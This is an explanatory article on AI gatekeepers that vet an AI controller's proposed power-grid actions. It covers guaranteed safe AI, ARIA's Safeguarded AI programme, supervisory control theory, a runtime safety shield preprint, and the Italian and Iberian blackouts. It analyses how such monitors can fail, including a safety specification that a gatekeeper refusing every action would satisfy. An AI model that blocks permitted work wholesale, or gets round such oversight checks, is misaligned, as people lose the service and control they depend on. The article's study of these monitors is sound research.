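# What an AI gatekeeper for the power grid may model and what it may control

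## What a grid gatekeeper is and why its limits are in question

A grid gatekeeper is an AI-based system that screens actions proposed for a power grid, often by another AI system. It checks each action against a mathematical model of the grid and a formal statement of which outcomes are unacceptable, and it blocks any action that fails. The idea comes from AI safety researchers who want proof that a system will stay within bounds, which good test results cannot provide. To check actions, a grid gatekeeper may have to model things outside the grid, especially electricity markets and telecom networks, which other authorities oversee.

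In a hypothetical case, a windy northern region sends 400 megawatts (MW) to a southern city over two lines that can each carry 500 MW. An AI controller proposes raising the flow to 600 MW for the evening peak. One line could not carry that alone, so if either line fails, a signal over a telecom link must cut generation in the north before the surviving line overheats. That evening the telecom link is dropping messages. The gatekeeper cannot show that the signal would arrive, so it blocks the increase. A gas plant in the city runs instead, and electricity prices there go up.

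On paper, the gatekeeper governed only the grid. It gave the telecom company no instruction and placed no bid in the market. Yet it refused because of the condition of the telecom company's equipment, and the city's electricity buyers paid for the result. The claim that it governs only the grid would be harder to defend if the same refusal recurred every windy evening until the telecom company replaced the link, or if the gatekeeper had considered the price before refusing.

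### The grid terms behind the example

A power network stores very little energy, so supply has to match demand from second to second. Dispatch means deciding which power stations and batteries run, and at what output, to maintain that match. Human operators do this from control rooms, helped by automation that follows fixed rules, such as switching on backup power when voltage drops (Dalrymple, 2025, *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*). They also keep some plants running below capacity so that they have spare capacity when a forecast is wrong.

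A transfer limit is the most power that operators will let flow over a line or across the boundary between two regions. It is usually well below what the wires could carry, because operators plan for the grid to survive the loss of any one component (the N-1 rule). The two lines in the example could carry 1,000 MW between them, but if one fails, the whole flow moves to the other, so the limit is 500 MW. An automatic safeguard that cuts northern generation lets operators raise the limit, say to 700 MW, while it works. The safeguard depends on the telecom link, so the link adds 200 MW to the limit. When the link degrades, the limit falls back to 500 MW and the gatekeeper vetoes a proposal for 600 MW. It would have allowed 500 MW, but a veto only blocks the proposed action and leaves the controller to make the next proposal.

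Grids send measurements and control commands over telecom links, as well as protection signals like this one. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview about a British research programme, Dalrymple lists power grids among the infrastructure whose connections have moved from dedicated wires to the internet. A grid operator may therefore depend on equipment it neither owns nor maintains.

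Wholesale prices are what generators receive from the suppliers and large users who buy in bulk. When a flow reaches its transfer limit, no more cheap power can cross, so more expensive plants run on the importing side. If each region has its own price, the importing region's price rises. If a whole country trades at one price, as Great Britain does, the grid operator pays some plants to turn down and others to turn up, and customers cover the cost through their bills. Dalrymple puts Britain's total balancing costs at over £3 billion a year, only part of which is due to transfer limits.

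### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the family of methods to which the gatekeeper belongs. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs will affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies the guarantee, which may be a formal proof or an upper limit on the probability that the system breaches the specification.

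The definition sets a condition for each component. The specification should express how much risk a society tolerates, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier's guarantee must be quantitative, and it holds only relative to the world model. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, overestimating them where feasible. Under this definition, the necessary detail depends on the specification and the use, so the model need not cover everything, but the specification determines the model's scope. If overloaded lines are unacceptable, the model must include any telecom link whose failure can overload a line, whoever owns the link.

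Errors in the world model reduce the confidence that a safety proof can justify. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe over n steps deserves a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ in the real world. A controller that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps in a year, so a one-in-a-million chance of model error per step gives a lower bound of about 90% for the year. The true figure could be much higher, but a proof that looks close to certain on paper can rest on a model that justifies far less confidence.

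The word "gatekeeper" comes from *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative research. Dalrymple describes three jobs for AI: helping human experts write the world model and the specification, with people auditing every change; searching for proofs; and training a controller whose behaviour is easy to verify. These proofs can be very hard to find but still easy to check, so a small, formally verified program can check them, and nobody has to trust the AI that found them.

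In the main version of this scheme, the judgement happens once, before anyone connects the controller to the grid. The gatekeeper in the example instead checks while the system runs, which the thesis also allows. Before each action, the verifier must certify that a backup controller would very likely still be able to return the system to a safe state afterwards. If certification fails or time runs out, the backup controller takes over.

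A gatekeeper may refuse an action only because no proof of safety was ready in time, so a refusal is weak evidence that the action was dangerous. After a veto, the backup controller chooses the replacement action, so the actions it may take also need a limit.

### One in ten thousand

Dalrymple gives an example of what a safety specification might look like. In words, it reads:

Probability that (someone comes to harm when the AI controller runs, and the same person does not come to harm when the AI does nothing) < 1 in 10,000

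The verifier fixes one combination of everything unknown (the weather, equipment faults, demand) and runs the world model twice, once with the AI acting and once with it doing nothing. It then checks whether anyone is harmed in the first run but not in the second. The specification limits the total probability of the combinations in which this happens. Someone who loses heating in both runs does not count against the AI, because the AI made no difference to them.

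This is an illustration in a research thesis, and a working specification would need much more. For example, the formula has no time period. Dalrymple's article on blackouts mentions the same figure for nuclear power, where standards often require less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure per year. If a grid gatekeeper applied the figure to each action instead, and the controller acted every five minutes, the limit would permit about ten harmful events a year. "Doing nothing" is also unclear on a grid, because somebody has to keep dispatching power. It could mean holding the last approved schedule or handing over to the control room, and the choice of baseline may determine whether an action passes.

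More important for the question of scope, the formula includes no penalty for refusing an action. When the gatekeeper blocks an action and the grid carries on as if the AI had done nothing, the two runs are identical, so the probability of extra harm is zero. A gatekeeper that vetoed every proposal would therefore satisfy the specification. Neither the higher prices in the southern city nor a blackout that the blocked transfer would have prevented could count as a breach. The thesis does call for specifications of task success alongside those of safety, which would penalise a system that refuses everything. The mathematics does not determine how much weight success should get against safety, or whose success should count.

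The thesis leaves the word "harmed" for the people who write the model to define. If it covers only injury and loss of supply, the gatekeeper needs to model prices only so far as they affect power flows, for instance because generators respond to them. If it also covers financial loss, the gatekeeper has to predict prices and protect people from their effects. It would then have grounds to block a physically safe transfer because the transfer would raise somebody's bill. That definition would extend the gatekeeper's role into the market without any change to the wiring or software.

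### What it may know, stop and prevent

The gatekeeper's epistemic scope is everything it observes or models. Its actuation scope is the set of actions it can block, change or order. Its mandate is the set of harms that someone authorized to instruct it has told it to prevent. In the example, the epistemic scope includes the telecom link and may include prices, the actuation scope covers the proposed transfer, and the mandate is presumably to prevent overloads and blackouts.

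The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires a wider epistemic scope but does not widen the actuation scope or the mandate to match. Dalrymple planned for the wider epistemic scope in the 2024 thesis, wanting models from different fields to fit together, and gave the example of an epidemic lockdown changing the demand for electricity. The same veto can have different effects depending on the information behind it. A refusal that depends on the state of a telecom link gives the link's owner a reason to change how it runs the link, and a refusal that depends on a price gives traders something to exploit. A designer could reasonably say that a system that can only stop grid actions still governs only the grid, however much it knows. Whether the pressure on others ever amounts to control is partly a legal matter, with tests of its own.

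The AI safety literature has not settled who has authority over the systems that a gatekeeper models. Dalrymple and colleagues define what a world model must include but do not address this question. Their appeal to collective deliberation is a start, because a mandate needs a source, but a body does not gain authority over telecom maintenance by deliberating about grid risk.

### Where the proposal stands

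ARIA's 2024 thesis aimed for a demonstration in at least one narrow field, and its candidates included balancing electricity grids and managing 5G mobile networks. Nine research teams later worked on applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that one of them set out to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries with AI agents that learn to work together, a method that grid operators had not adopted because it lacked safety guarantees.

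The programme has since moved away from the grid. In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's interview that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities he had meant to fund would probably arrive anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, published in May 2026, his successor Ammann moved the £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof, called timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "less likely", and made cybersecurity the first field of application. Energy and telecommunications remain on her list of fields to enter as the tools mature. She also concedes that it may be infeasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and proposes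 using learned certificates instead, which are easier to check than to find. One question she leaves unanswered is how institutions can keep such technology accountable and open to challenge.

The change became firmer later in 2026. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million and confirms that a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, the category that includes grids, will not go ahead. Existing projects will run to their scheduled end, and a few may get extensions. ARIA also invites further cybersecurity proposals at any time and reviews them quarterly. The change is a setback for the grid gatekeeper in particular, since ARIA's call for application teams had tied success to showing that a gatekeeper "actually works in a safety-critical domain".

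The closest published design to a grid gatekeeper is *TwinGridShield* (2026), a proposed gate that checks an AI agent's grid actions before they take effect. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, the page for the Oxford project on vehicles and batteries, lists supporting the gatekeeper workflow as an objective and reports research papers as the project's results so far. None of these accounts describes a gatekeeper in service on a live grid, though a utility could be running one without having published anything about it.

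The AI that utilities use is more modest than a gatekeeper. Grid operators already have AI that monitors transmission lines and isolates faults, according to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that utilities use AI to prioritize maintenance and forecast demand, but hold back from wider use partly because they cannot audit its output. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done or why. Such a utility could not tell whether a gatekeeper's veto was based on the state of a line, a telecom fault or a price.

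## Listing what the gatekeeper sees, what it can stop and what it affects

To find out how far a grid gatekeeper reaches, an auditor can start by listing the information it has (its epistemic scope), the actions it can take (its actuation scope), and every outcome, on the grid or outside it, that depends on how it uses its veto (its effect scope). An engineer can compile the first two lists from the software and its connections. The third takes more work, and it can include markets and telecom networks even if nobody gave the gatekeeper any power over them.

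### A small grid to practise on

Suppose a grid has two regions, North and South, joined by a single line. North has ample power at £40 per megawatt-hour (MWh). South needs 1,500 MW, and its own plants can supply 700 MW at £60 and another 500 MW at £120. The line can carry 900 MW if the protection signals between its two ends have a backup telecom link. Without the backup, one more telecom fault could leave the line unprotected, so the limit falls to 600 MW.

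At 900 MW, South covers the rest of its demand with 600 MW from its £60 plants. At 600 MW, it needs all 700 MW from those plants and another 200 MW from the £120 plants. The electricity market and the telecom network are neighbouring systems, meaning they affect the grid or depend on it, but other authorities are responsible for them.

### How to write each list

The first list should include anything that could change a verdict. An auditor can test for this by varying one input while holding the others fixed, and checking whether any approval turns into a refusal. The list should also include quantities that the gatekeeper estimates rather than measures. For example, a gatekeeper with no price feed can work out that South's price has probably reached £120 when it sees the £120 plants start up.

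For the second list, the auditor notes whether the gatekeeper can block, alter or issue each command that passes through it. The list also includes any orders that a backup controller can give after the gatekeeper refuses a command.

The third list comes from comparing two ways of using the veto, both of which the rules permit. Suppose the rules let the gatekeeper treat the backup link as down either after one lost message or after ten minutes of silence. The auditor fixes the weather, the demand and the equipment faults, runs a model of the grid and its surroundings once with each setting, and writes down whatever differs. In symbols, an outcome Y is in the effect scope if

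Y(A, ω) ≠ Y(B, ω)

for some permitted policies A and B and some plausible combination ω of everything the gatekeeper does not choose. Dalrymple's harm formula also compares two runs of a model, but one of his runs has the AI doing nothing. Here both runs have a working gatekeeper, so the comparison isolates what the rules leave to it.

If the rules allowed only one verdict in each situation, the third list would be empty. The gatekeeper's refusals would still change which plants run in South, but the people who wrote the rules would have made that decision. Real rules are unlikely to determine every verdict, because somebody has to set thresholds, time limits and modelling assumptions, and several settings will usually be defensible.

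For a gatekeeper on the small grid, the lists might look like this:

| | Reads or models | Can block | Affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Line flow, demand, plant output | Flow schedules, disconnections | Line flow, which plants run, which streets have power |
| Electricity market | Price forecast | Nothing | South's price, income of plants and traders |
| Telecom network | State of the backup link | Nothing | Pressure to repair the link, service at sites that need grid power |

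The column for what the gatekeeper affects is longer than the column for what it can stop, because the grid passes the effects of a refusal on to other people. For example, blocking a transfer raises South's price, even without a command that sets prices.

The effect scope can also exceed the epistemic scope, which is easier to overlook. If the designers removed the price forecast, the market would disappear from the first list, but South's price would stay on the third, because a gatekeeper that reads only line flows and the state of the link still changes the price each time it refuses a transfer. Withholding market information therefore prevents the system from aiming at a price but not from affecting it.

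The same gap limits how the auditor can compile the third list. The gatekeeper's own world model can show effects only on things it contains. If the model has no entry for the batteries at a mobile phone site, both runs will show the site working normally after its power goes off. The auditor needs a wider model, or people from the telecom company and the market operator who can say how a refusal affects them.

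### What control theory says about seeing and stopping

Since the 1980s, control engineers have distinguished the events a controller can observe from those it can prevent. Supervisory control theory deals with systems that change state through abrupt events at unpredictable moments, such as a machine breaking down or a network sending a packet. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, a 1989 survey by the theory's founders, Ramadge and Wonham, illustrates it with a machine that can be idle, working or down, and four events that move it between those states. The model describes the machine's behaviour as the set of all physically possible sequences of events.

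The theory classifies events by whether the supervisor can detect them (observable) and, separately, by whether it can prevent them (controllable). The supervisor can disable controllable events, but the system determines which of the remaining events occurs. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, explain that the founders chose the word "supervisor" for an agent that disables events because "controller" conventionally meant one that forces them. A gatekeeper that can only veto is a supervisor in this sense.

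Some events are uncontrollable for technical reasons. The lecture slides *Supervisory Control* (Lima, 2002) give faults, high-priority events and hardware limits as examples. A designer could also mark every market bid and telecom repair as uncontrollable because the gatekeeper has no legal authority over them, so that the mathematical model includes the limits of its authority.

Four events on the small grid are enough to show how the theory works:

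- **Raise:** the AI controller raises the flow from 600 MW to 900 MW. The gatekeeper can prevent this.
- **Lower:** the AI controller returns the flow to 600 MW. The gatekeeper can prevent this too.
- **Fail:** the backup telecom link fails. The gatekeeper cannot prevent this.
- **Mend:** the telecom company repairs the link. The gatekeeper has no authority to prevent or order this.

The flow starts at 600 MW with the link working. Let L be the set of all histories (sequences of events) that could happen, and K the set of those that the specification accepts, where every earlier stage of an accepted history is also accepted. The controllability condition is:

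If s is in K, u is an uncontrollable event, and su is in L, then su is in K.

Here su means the history s followed by the event u. In words, an acceptable history must remain acceptable if an event that the supervisor cannot prevent occurs next.

A strict specification might be that the flow must never be at 900 MW while the link is down. It allows the history "raise" but not "raise, fail", and the gatekeeper cannot prevent "fail", so the specification is not controllable. A supervisor could enforce it only by never allowing "raise", which would hold the line at 600 MW permanently. A weaker specification is that nobody may raise the flow while the link is down. Only "raise" can breach it, and the gatekeeper can block "raise", so this specification is controllable. However, it lets the flow remain at 900 MW after a failure until the controller lowers it.

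The second condition concerns what the supervisor can see. Tong and Cai (2026), in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, restate it in a form that amounts to this:

Suppose s and s′ are both in K and look the same to the supervisor. If e is a controllable event, se is in K, and s′e is in L, then s′e is also in K.

In words, when two histories look the same to the supervisor, a single verdict must be right after both. Suppose the gatekeeper has no data from the telecom link. It then cannot distinguish a history in which nothing has happened from one in which the link has failed. "Raise" is acceptable after the first but not the second, so no single verdict is right for both, and even the weaker specification fails. To be safe, the gatekeeper would have to block "raise" in every case. With a data feed that shows "fail" and "mend", it can block "raise" when the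 link is down and allow it otherwise.

Tong and Cai note that a supervisor that permits exactly the histories in K exists if and only if K meets both conditions. The example therefore gives a formal reason to let the gatekeeper read more than it controls, because the telecom feed allowed it to block less often without adding to the events it could block.

Ramadge and Wonham also required the supervisor to allow as much behaviour as the specification permits, which rules out one that simply refuses everything. There is a single least restrictive solution when the supervisor can see every event, but Wonham and colleagues explain that one may not exist when some events are hidden. There may instead be several supervisors that cannot be relaxed further without violating the specification, each allowing something that another forbids. Somebody then has to choose between them, and the theory gives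 no basis for preferring one that favours South's electricity buyers over one that favours the telecom company.

### Indirect effects that the theory leaves out

Neither condition restricts a veto's indirect effects, which can include preventing people outside the gatekeeper's authority from acting. Suppose there is a fifth event, "sell", in which a trader sells the extra northern power in South. It can happen only after "raise", and the designer has marked it uncontrollable because the gatekeeper has no authority over trade. When the gatekeeper blocks "raise", the trader can never sell. Yet the gatekeeper has not disabled "sell" in the theory's sense, and the controllability condition still holds, because it covers only uncontrollable events that are possible at that point.

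The model also leaves out incentives. Suppose complaints about refused transfers lead the telecom company to start repairing its link on Monday instead of Friday. Ramadge and Wonham's basic model records the order of events but not their timing, so the history is still "fail, mend". The gatekeeper has changed how another company runs its business without forcing or disabling anything. Existing models with timing and probabilities could record the earlier repair, but they would predict it only if somebody had also modelled how the company responds to pressure.

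Another problem arises when the neighbouring system has its own supervisor. Wonham and colleagues warn that separate supervisors, each enforcing its own specification, can block each other until they deadlock. After a blackout, for instance, a grid gatekeeper might keep a district disconnected until its telecom link works, but the link cannot work until the district has power. Checking for such conflicts requires a model of both systems together, and the number of joint states grows quickly, reaching almost ten million for ten machines with five states each.

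### A shield that also picks the replacement

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a check on an AI controller in enough detail to list what the check sees, what it can stop and what it affects. The controller learns by trial and error in a grid simulator, and a fixed piece of software, the shield, examines each action before the simulator carries it out.

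The shield begins by predicting how heavily the proposed action would load each line. If s is the present state of the grid, a the proposed action and f the simulator, the predicted loading of line ℓ is

ρ̂(ℓ) = ρ(ℓ, f(s, a))

where ρ is the line's loading as a fraction of its thermal limit. A value of 0.9 means 90% of what the line can safely carry. The simulation looks one step ahead.

The shield then applies its admissibility test. It takes the most heavily loaded line and accepts the action if

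max ρ̂(ℓ) ≤ ρ_max

with ρ_max typically set to 1.0. One overloaded line anywhere on the grid is enough for a refusal.

If the action fails the test, the shield looks for a substitute in a small set of actions prepared in advance. It keeps those that pass and picks the one that differs from the proposed action in the fewest controls. Malik presents this as preserving as much of the controller's intent as possible.

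Choosing a substitute gives the gatekeeper more control than a veto does, because the gatekeeper then decides what happens. Suppose the controller on the small grid proposes 900 MW while the backup link is down. Schedules of 600 MW, 300 MW and zero are all safe for the line, and each changes only the flow setting. Malik's rule ranks them equally because it counts the number of changes and ignores their size. The tie-breaking rule therefore determines how many of South's expensive plants run. At zero, no line would be overloaded, but South would be 300 MW short even with all its plants running.

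Tong and Cai treat the power to order an event as separate from the power to veto one, and they call it forcing. A forced event pre-empts every other event possible at that moment, including those the supervisor cannot disable. If the link fails while the line carries 900 MW, a gatekeeper with only a veto must wait for the controller to choose "lower", while one that can force events can order it. Forcing also has side effects when the supervisor cannot see everything. In one of Tong and Cai's examples, forcing an event to prevent a violation after one history also rules out a harmless event after another history that looks the same to the supervisor. An auditor should therefore record orders and substitutes separately from vetoes on the second list.

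Malik's appendix describes a different shield, which replaces a refused action with no action, sets the threshold at 0.98, and judges only two kinds of action, doing nothing and disconnecting a single line. Doing nothing is closer to a pure veto, but the designer still picked it in advance, and it can be the wrong replacement if a line is already overheating. The two thresholds also illustrate how permitted settings create an effect scope. For a line with a thermal limit of 900 MW, moving from 1.0 to 0.98 lowers the highest permitted flow by 18 MW, and South has to find that power elsewhere.

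Malik tested several versions in simulated runs of up to 200 steps. One set of controllers chose grid actions directly, and another used a high-level policy to set goals and a lower level to carry them out. The results below are averages, and "peak loading" is the highest loading on any line during a run.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
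| Small grid, normal conditions | Direct, no shield | 164.3 | 0.92 | not given |
| | Direct, shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | not given |
| Small grid, a line forced out | Direct, no shield | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Direct, shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Two levels, shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid, no retraining | Direct, no shield | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Shield only | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
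| | Two levels, no shield | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Two levels, shield | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The shield helped most on the small grid after a line outage, where it roughly tripled the time that the direct controller survived. However, lines still went well over their limits, with a peak loading of 1.14, even though Malik describes the limits as hard invariants. Supervisory control theory suggests that this happened because a line outage is an uncontrollable event, and refusing the controller's next action cannot undo the overload that the outage has already caused.

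The two-level controller did far better in the same test, but its shield intervened on average only once every four runs. The controller may therefore account for most of the improvement, but Malik reports no test of it without the shield under those conditions. On the large grid, the direct controller survived every step without a shield, and its peak loading was almost the same as the full system's. The preprint still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures. It clearly describes how a shield can work, but is much weaker as evidence that one would protect a real grid.

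The shield reads line loadings, plant output, demand and the layout of the network, but no prices or telecom data. It can block the controller's actions, and in one version it also picks substitutes. Malik measured survival and line loading, so an auditor can learn little from the experiments about what the shield affects. On a real grid, keeping a line open or closed changes where power can flow and which plants can sell it, so the shield would affect the market even though it doesn't read prices.

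### A human operator who watches more than it commands

Human grid operators have long been able to see more than they can stop. In North America, a Reliability Coordinator has the highest operating authority over its part of the grid, under standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It must monitor what the standards call the Wide Area. OpenEI's *Definition*, an online copy of the glossary entry, defines this as the coordinator's entire area together with "critical flow and status information" from adjacent areas, as determined by detailed system studies. The coordinator needs this information to calculate Interconnected Reliability Operating Limits, which, if exceeded, could lead to instability or cascading blackouts.

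The coordinator's power to give orders is narrower. NERC's standard IRO-001-4 requires each coordinator to look after the reliability of its own area, either by acting directly or by issuing Operating Instructions, which are commands to change or preserve the state of grid equipment. Grid companies and plant operators must comply with an instruction unless they physically cannot or doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. A coordinator that sees trouble building in the next area has to work with the coordinator there.

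A limit for a gatekeeper could tie outside information to a purpose, as the Wide Area definition does. The coordinator gets data from neighboring areas because it needs them for a particular calculation, and studies have to establish that need. A similar clause could let a gatekeeper read the state of a telecom link to calculate a transfer limit, without giving it access to the telecom company's customer records.

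The North American precedent has weaknesses as a model for markets and telecoms. The neighbour there is another grid area, whose coordinator has the same mandate and follows the same standards. A telecom company has different duties, and a trader has to help keep the grid within its limits only as far as the market rules require. A coordinator's instructions can also have effects outside its own area, because power flows along every available path. An order to reduce a plant's output in one area can change the load on lines in the next.

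### Four vetoes to tell apart

Four invented vetoes on the small grid show what the lists can and cannot distinguish.

**V1.** The controller proposes a flow of 900 MW while the backup telecom link is down. The limit in that condition is 600 MW, so the gatekeeper blocks the proposal.

**V2.** The link is working, and the controller proposes 900 MW from North and 600 MW from South's £60 plants. The gatekeeper's forecast shows a price spike later that evening. The £60 plants have limited fuel, and their owners would earn more by saving it for the spike than by following the schedule. If they held back all 700 MW, the line and the £120 plants could supply at most 1,400 MW, 100 MW less than South needs, so the gatekeeper blocks the schedule.

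**V3.** The link is working, the plants will follow the schedule, and 900 MW is safe. A trading firm has bought power in advance, expecting high prices in South, and cheap northern power would bankrupt it. The gatekeeper blocks the 900 MW to keep the firm solvent.

**V4.** The controller proposes disconnecting a feeder, a local line that supplies part of a town, for six hours of repairs. The rest of the grid would be safe. The feeder also supplies a mobile exchange, which routes calls for a phone network and has batteries that last four hours. The gatekeeper blocks the disconnection because the exchange would have no power for the last two hours.

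| Veto | Action blocked | Outside information used | Harm the veto is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 900 MW flow | State of the telecom link | Unsafe flow on the line |
| V2 | Schedule for the line and plants | Price forecast | Shortage of power in South |
| V3 | 900 MW flow | Price forecast, the firm's finances | A trading firm's collapse |
| V4 | Feeder disconnection | Battery life at the exchange | Loss of mobile service |

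All four vetoes block a grid action, so confining the gatekeeper to grid actions would permit all of them. Restricting its data would work little better. Banning price forecasts would stop V3, but it would also stop V2, which prevents a power shortage. Banning telecom data would stop V4 but also V1.

Even the list of effects may not distinguish V1 from V3. If the flow stays at 600 MW after either refusal, South runs the same plants and its buyers pay the same extra cost. A log of only the proposal, the verdict and the resulting flow would be identical for both. To tell them apart, an auditor would need to know the state of the backup link at the time and which harm the gatekeeper based its refusal on.

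## Deciding how much of the market and telecom networks to model

A gatekeeper will approve dangerous actions if its world model leaves out too much of the market and telecom networks. Including too much gives it data that somebody could misuse and more grounds for refusing actions. Guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to include whatever is relevant to the safety specification, so the designer needs a way to decide what is relevant.

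### A test for each variable

A workable test is to include a neighbouring variable if some plausible value of it would change a verdict about grid safety. Let a be a proposed action, x the state of the grid, z the variable in question, and w everything else outside the grid. Let S(a, x, w, z) be the correct verdict on whether the action is safe. The gatekeeper needs z if

S(a, x, w, z₁) ≠ S(a, x, w, z₂)

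for some action that the controller could propose, some plausible x and w, and two plausible values z₁ and z₂.

"Safe" covers only the harms in the gatekeeper's mandate, which on the small grid are overloads and power shortages. Without this limit, the test would be circular, because if the gatekeeper tried to protect trading firms, their finances would change its verdicts, and the test would then justify reading their accounts.

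Engineers should run the relevance test on a wider model of the grid and its surroundings before they settle the gatekeeper's inputs. An auditor can later vary those inputs to see which ones the finished gatekeeper uses, but this won't reveal anything relevant that was left out. Engineers should also vary several things at once. If the line's main and backup telecom links can each carry the protection signal, the signal still arrives when either one fails. Engineers who test the links separately might therefore conclude that neither matters, even though the line has no protection if both fail.

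The designer needs to define "plausible" with a number. If the specification tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, as in Dalrymple's illustration, the designer might leave out a variable that would change the verdict in one case in 100,000. Ten such omissions could use up the whole allowance, so the designer has to add them up as well as judge each one.

On the small grid, the state of the backup telecom link passes the test because the verdict in V1 depends on it. The gatekeeper needs to model only whether the link works. The cause of a fault changes no verdict, so the telecom company doesn't have to disclose it.

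Whether battery backup at a telephone exchange passes the test depends on what the exchange carries. In V4, the gatekeeper blocks six hours of repairs to a feeder because a mobile exchange has only four hours of battery power. If the exchange carries only public calls, battery life doesn't affect grid safety, so the variable fails. If the exchange also carries the line's backup link, the link will go down after four hours and the transfer limit will fall to 600 MW, so the variable passes. INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*, an article from a Portuguese research institute, reports that batteries at mobile base stations last between two and eight hours. The verdict on a six-hour repair could therefore differ between sites, and the designer needs a map of which grid signals run through which sites.

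Price forecasts pass, but sometimes a designer can do without them. In V2, the verdict depends on whether South's £60 plants, which can produce 700 MW, will produce at least the 100 MW that the line and the £120 plants cannot cover. A price forecast helps to predict this, but if the owners made a binding promise to produce that 100 MW, no forecast would change the verdict.

The gatekeeper doesn't need to model traders' finances. In V3, a flow of 900 MW is equally safe for the line whether the trading firm survives or collapses. On the small grid the firm only holds contracts, so its collapse doesn't switch anything off. If it owned a power plant, bankruptcy could stop it from delivering power it had sold, and the gatekeeper would need to know whether the plant was going to run. The plant's declared output would be better evidence of that than the firm's accounts.

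### The Italian blackout and a disputed model of it

On 28 September 2003, nearly all of Italy lost power. A Swiss line carrying power towards Italy discharged into a tree and disconnected, and operators could not reconnect it. The power it had carried moved to other lines, and 24 minutes later a second, overloaded Swiss line also discharged into a tree. Italy's remaining connections to its neighbours then tripped within seconds, and the Italian grid collapsed a few minutes later.

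The inquiry by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's grid operators, blamed the failed reconnection, poor tree cutting, the instability of the Italian grid once isolated, and a response that was too slow and too small. It did not list a telecom failure among the root causes. Italian operators reduced imports after a phone call from Switzerland, but by too little. The load on a foreign power line was the outside variable that would have changed their decisions.

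The blackout became famous in network science for a different reason. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) used it as an example of power and communication networks disabling each other. According to the paper, power station shutdowns disabled nodes of the internet communication network, and the loss of those nodes shut down more power stations.

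Their mathematical model has two networks with equal numbers of nodes, and each node depends on one partner in the other network. First, some nodes are removed at random from one network, and their partners fail too. Any node cut off from the largest remaining cluster in its own network then fails, along with its partner, and this repeats until no more nodes fail.

A single random network with an average of k connections per node keeps a large connected cluster as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive the initial removal. The coupled pair needs about 2.46/k. With an average of four connections per node, a single network can lose nearly 75% of its nodes before the large cluster disappears, while the coupled pair can lose only about 39%. The pair also collapses abruptly at its limit, whereas the cluster in a single network shrinks gradually as losses approach 75%.

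These results depend on the assumption that a power station stops when its communication node does, but most real stations would keep running. The model also has no electrical flows, so it cannot show a line overloading when its neighbour fails, as happened in Switzerland. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) compared models of this kind with models that include the physics of power flow. In most of the physical models, more coupling between power and communications made the grid less vulnerable. It did harm only in an extreme case where communication failures immediately caused grid failures.

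The criticism affects how a gatekeeper should treat the backup link. When the link fails on the small grid, the line can still carry 600 MW. A model built on Buldyrev and colleagues' assumption would treat the line as lost, so a gatekeeper using that model would refuse any flow. The gatekeeper would cause a shortage in South by overestimating how much the grid depends on telecoms.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

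A blackout hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, cutting power to more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren consider only the Italian blackout comparable in severity in continental Europe. A 49-member panel, mainly from grid operators and regulators, investigated the Iberian blackout and published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary by the European association of grid operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of oscillations, weak voltage control and plants disconnecting in quick succession.

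Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so a drop in output raised the voltage. The higher voltage made some plants disconnect, which removed more absorption and raised the voltage further. According to the timeline in ENTSO-E's presentation *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), 355 MW of generation disconnected at 12:32:57, another 727 MW at 12:33:16 and 928 MW one second later. All the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected at 12:33:21.

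A gatekeeper with perfect information about telecoms could still have missed these disconnections. Power Magazine reports that grid operators could neither monitor nor control most of the small rooftop solar systems that tripped as the voltage rose. Some larger plants were set to disconnect at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, so a world model that relied on the official settings would have predicted that they would stay connected.

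Earlier that day, operators had calmed the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. This also raised the voltage, but it stayed within Spain's permitted range. A gatekeeper that checked these measures against that range would have approved them. The range left little margin, because its upper limit was 435 kilovolts and some plants were allowed to disconnect above that level.

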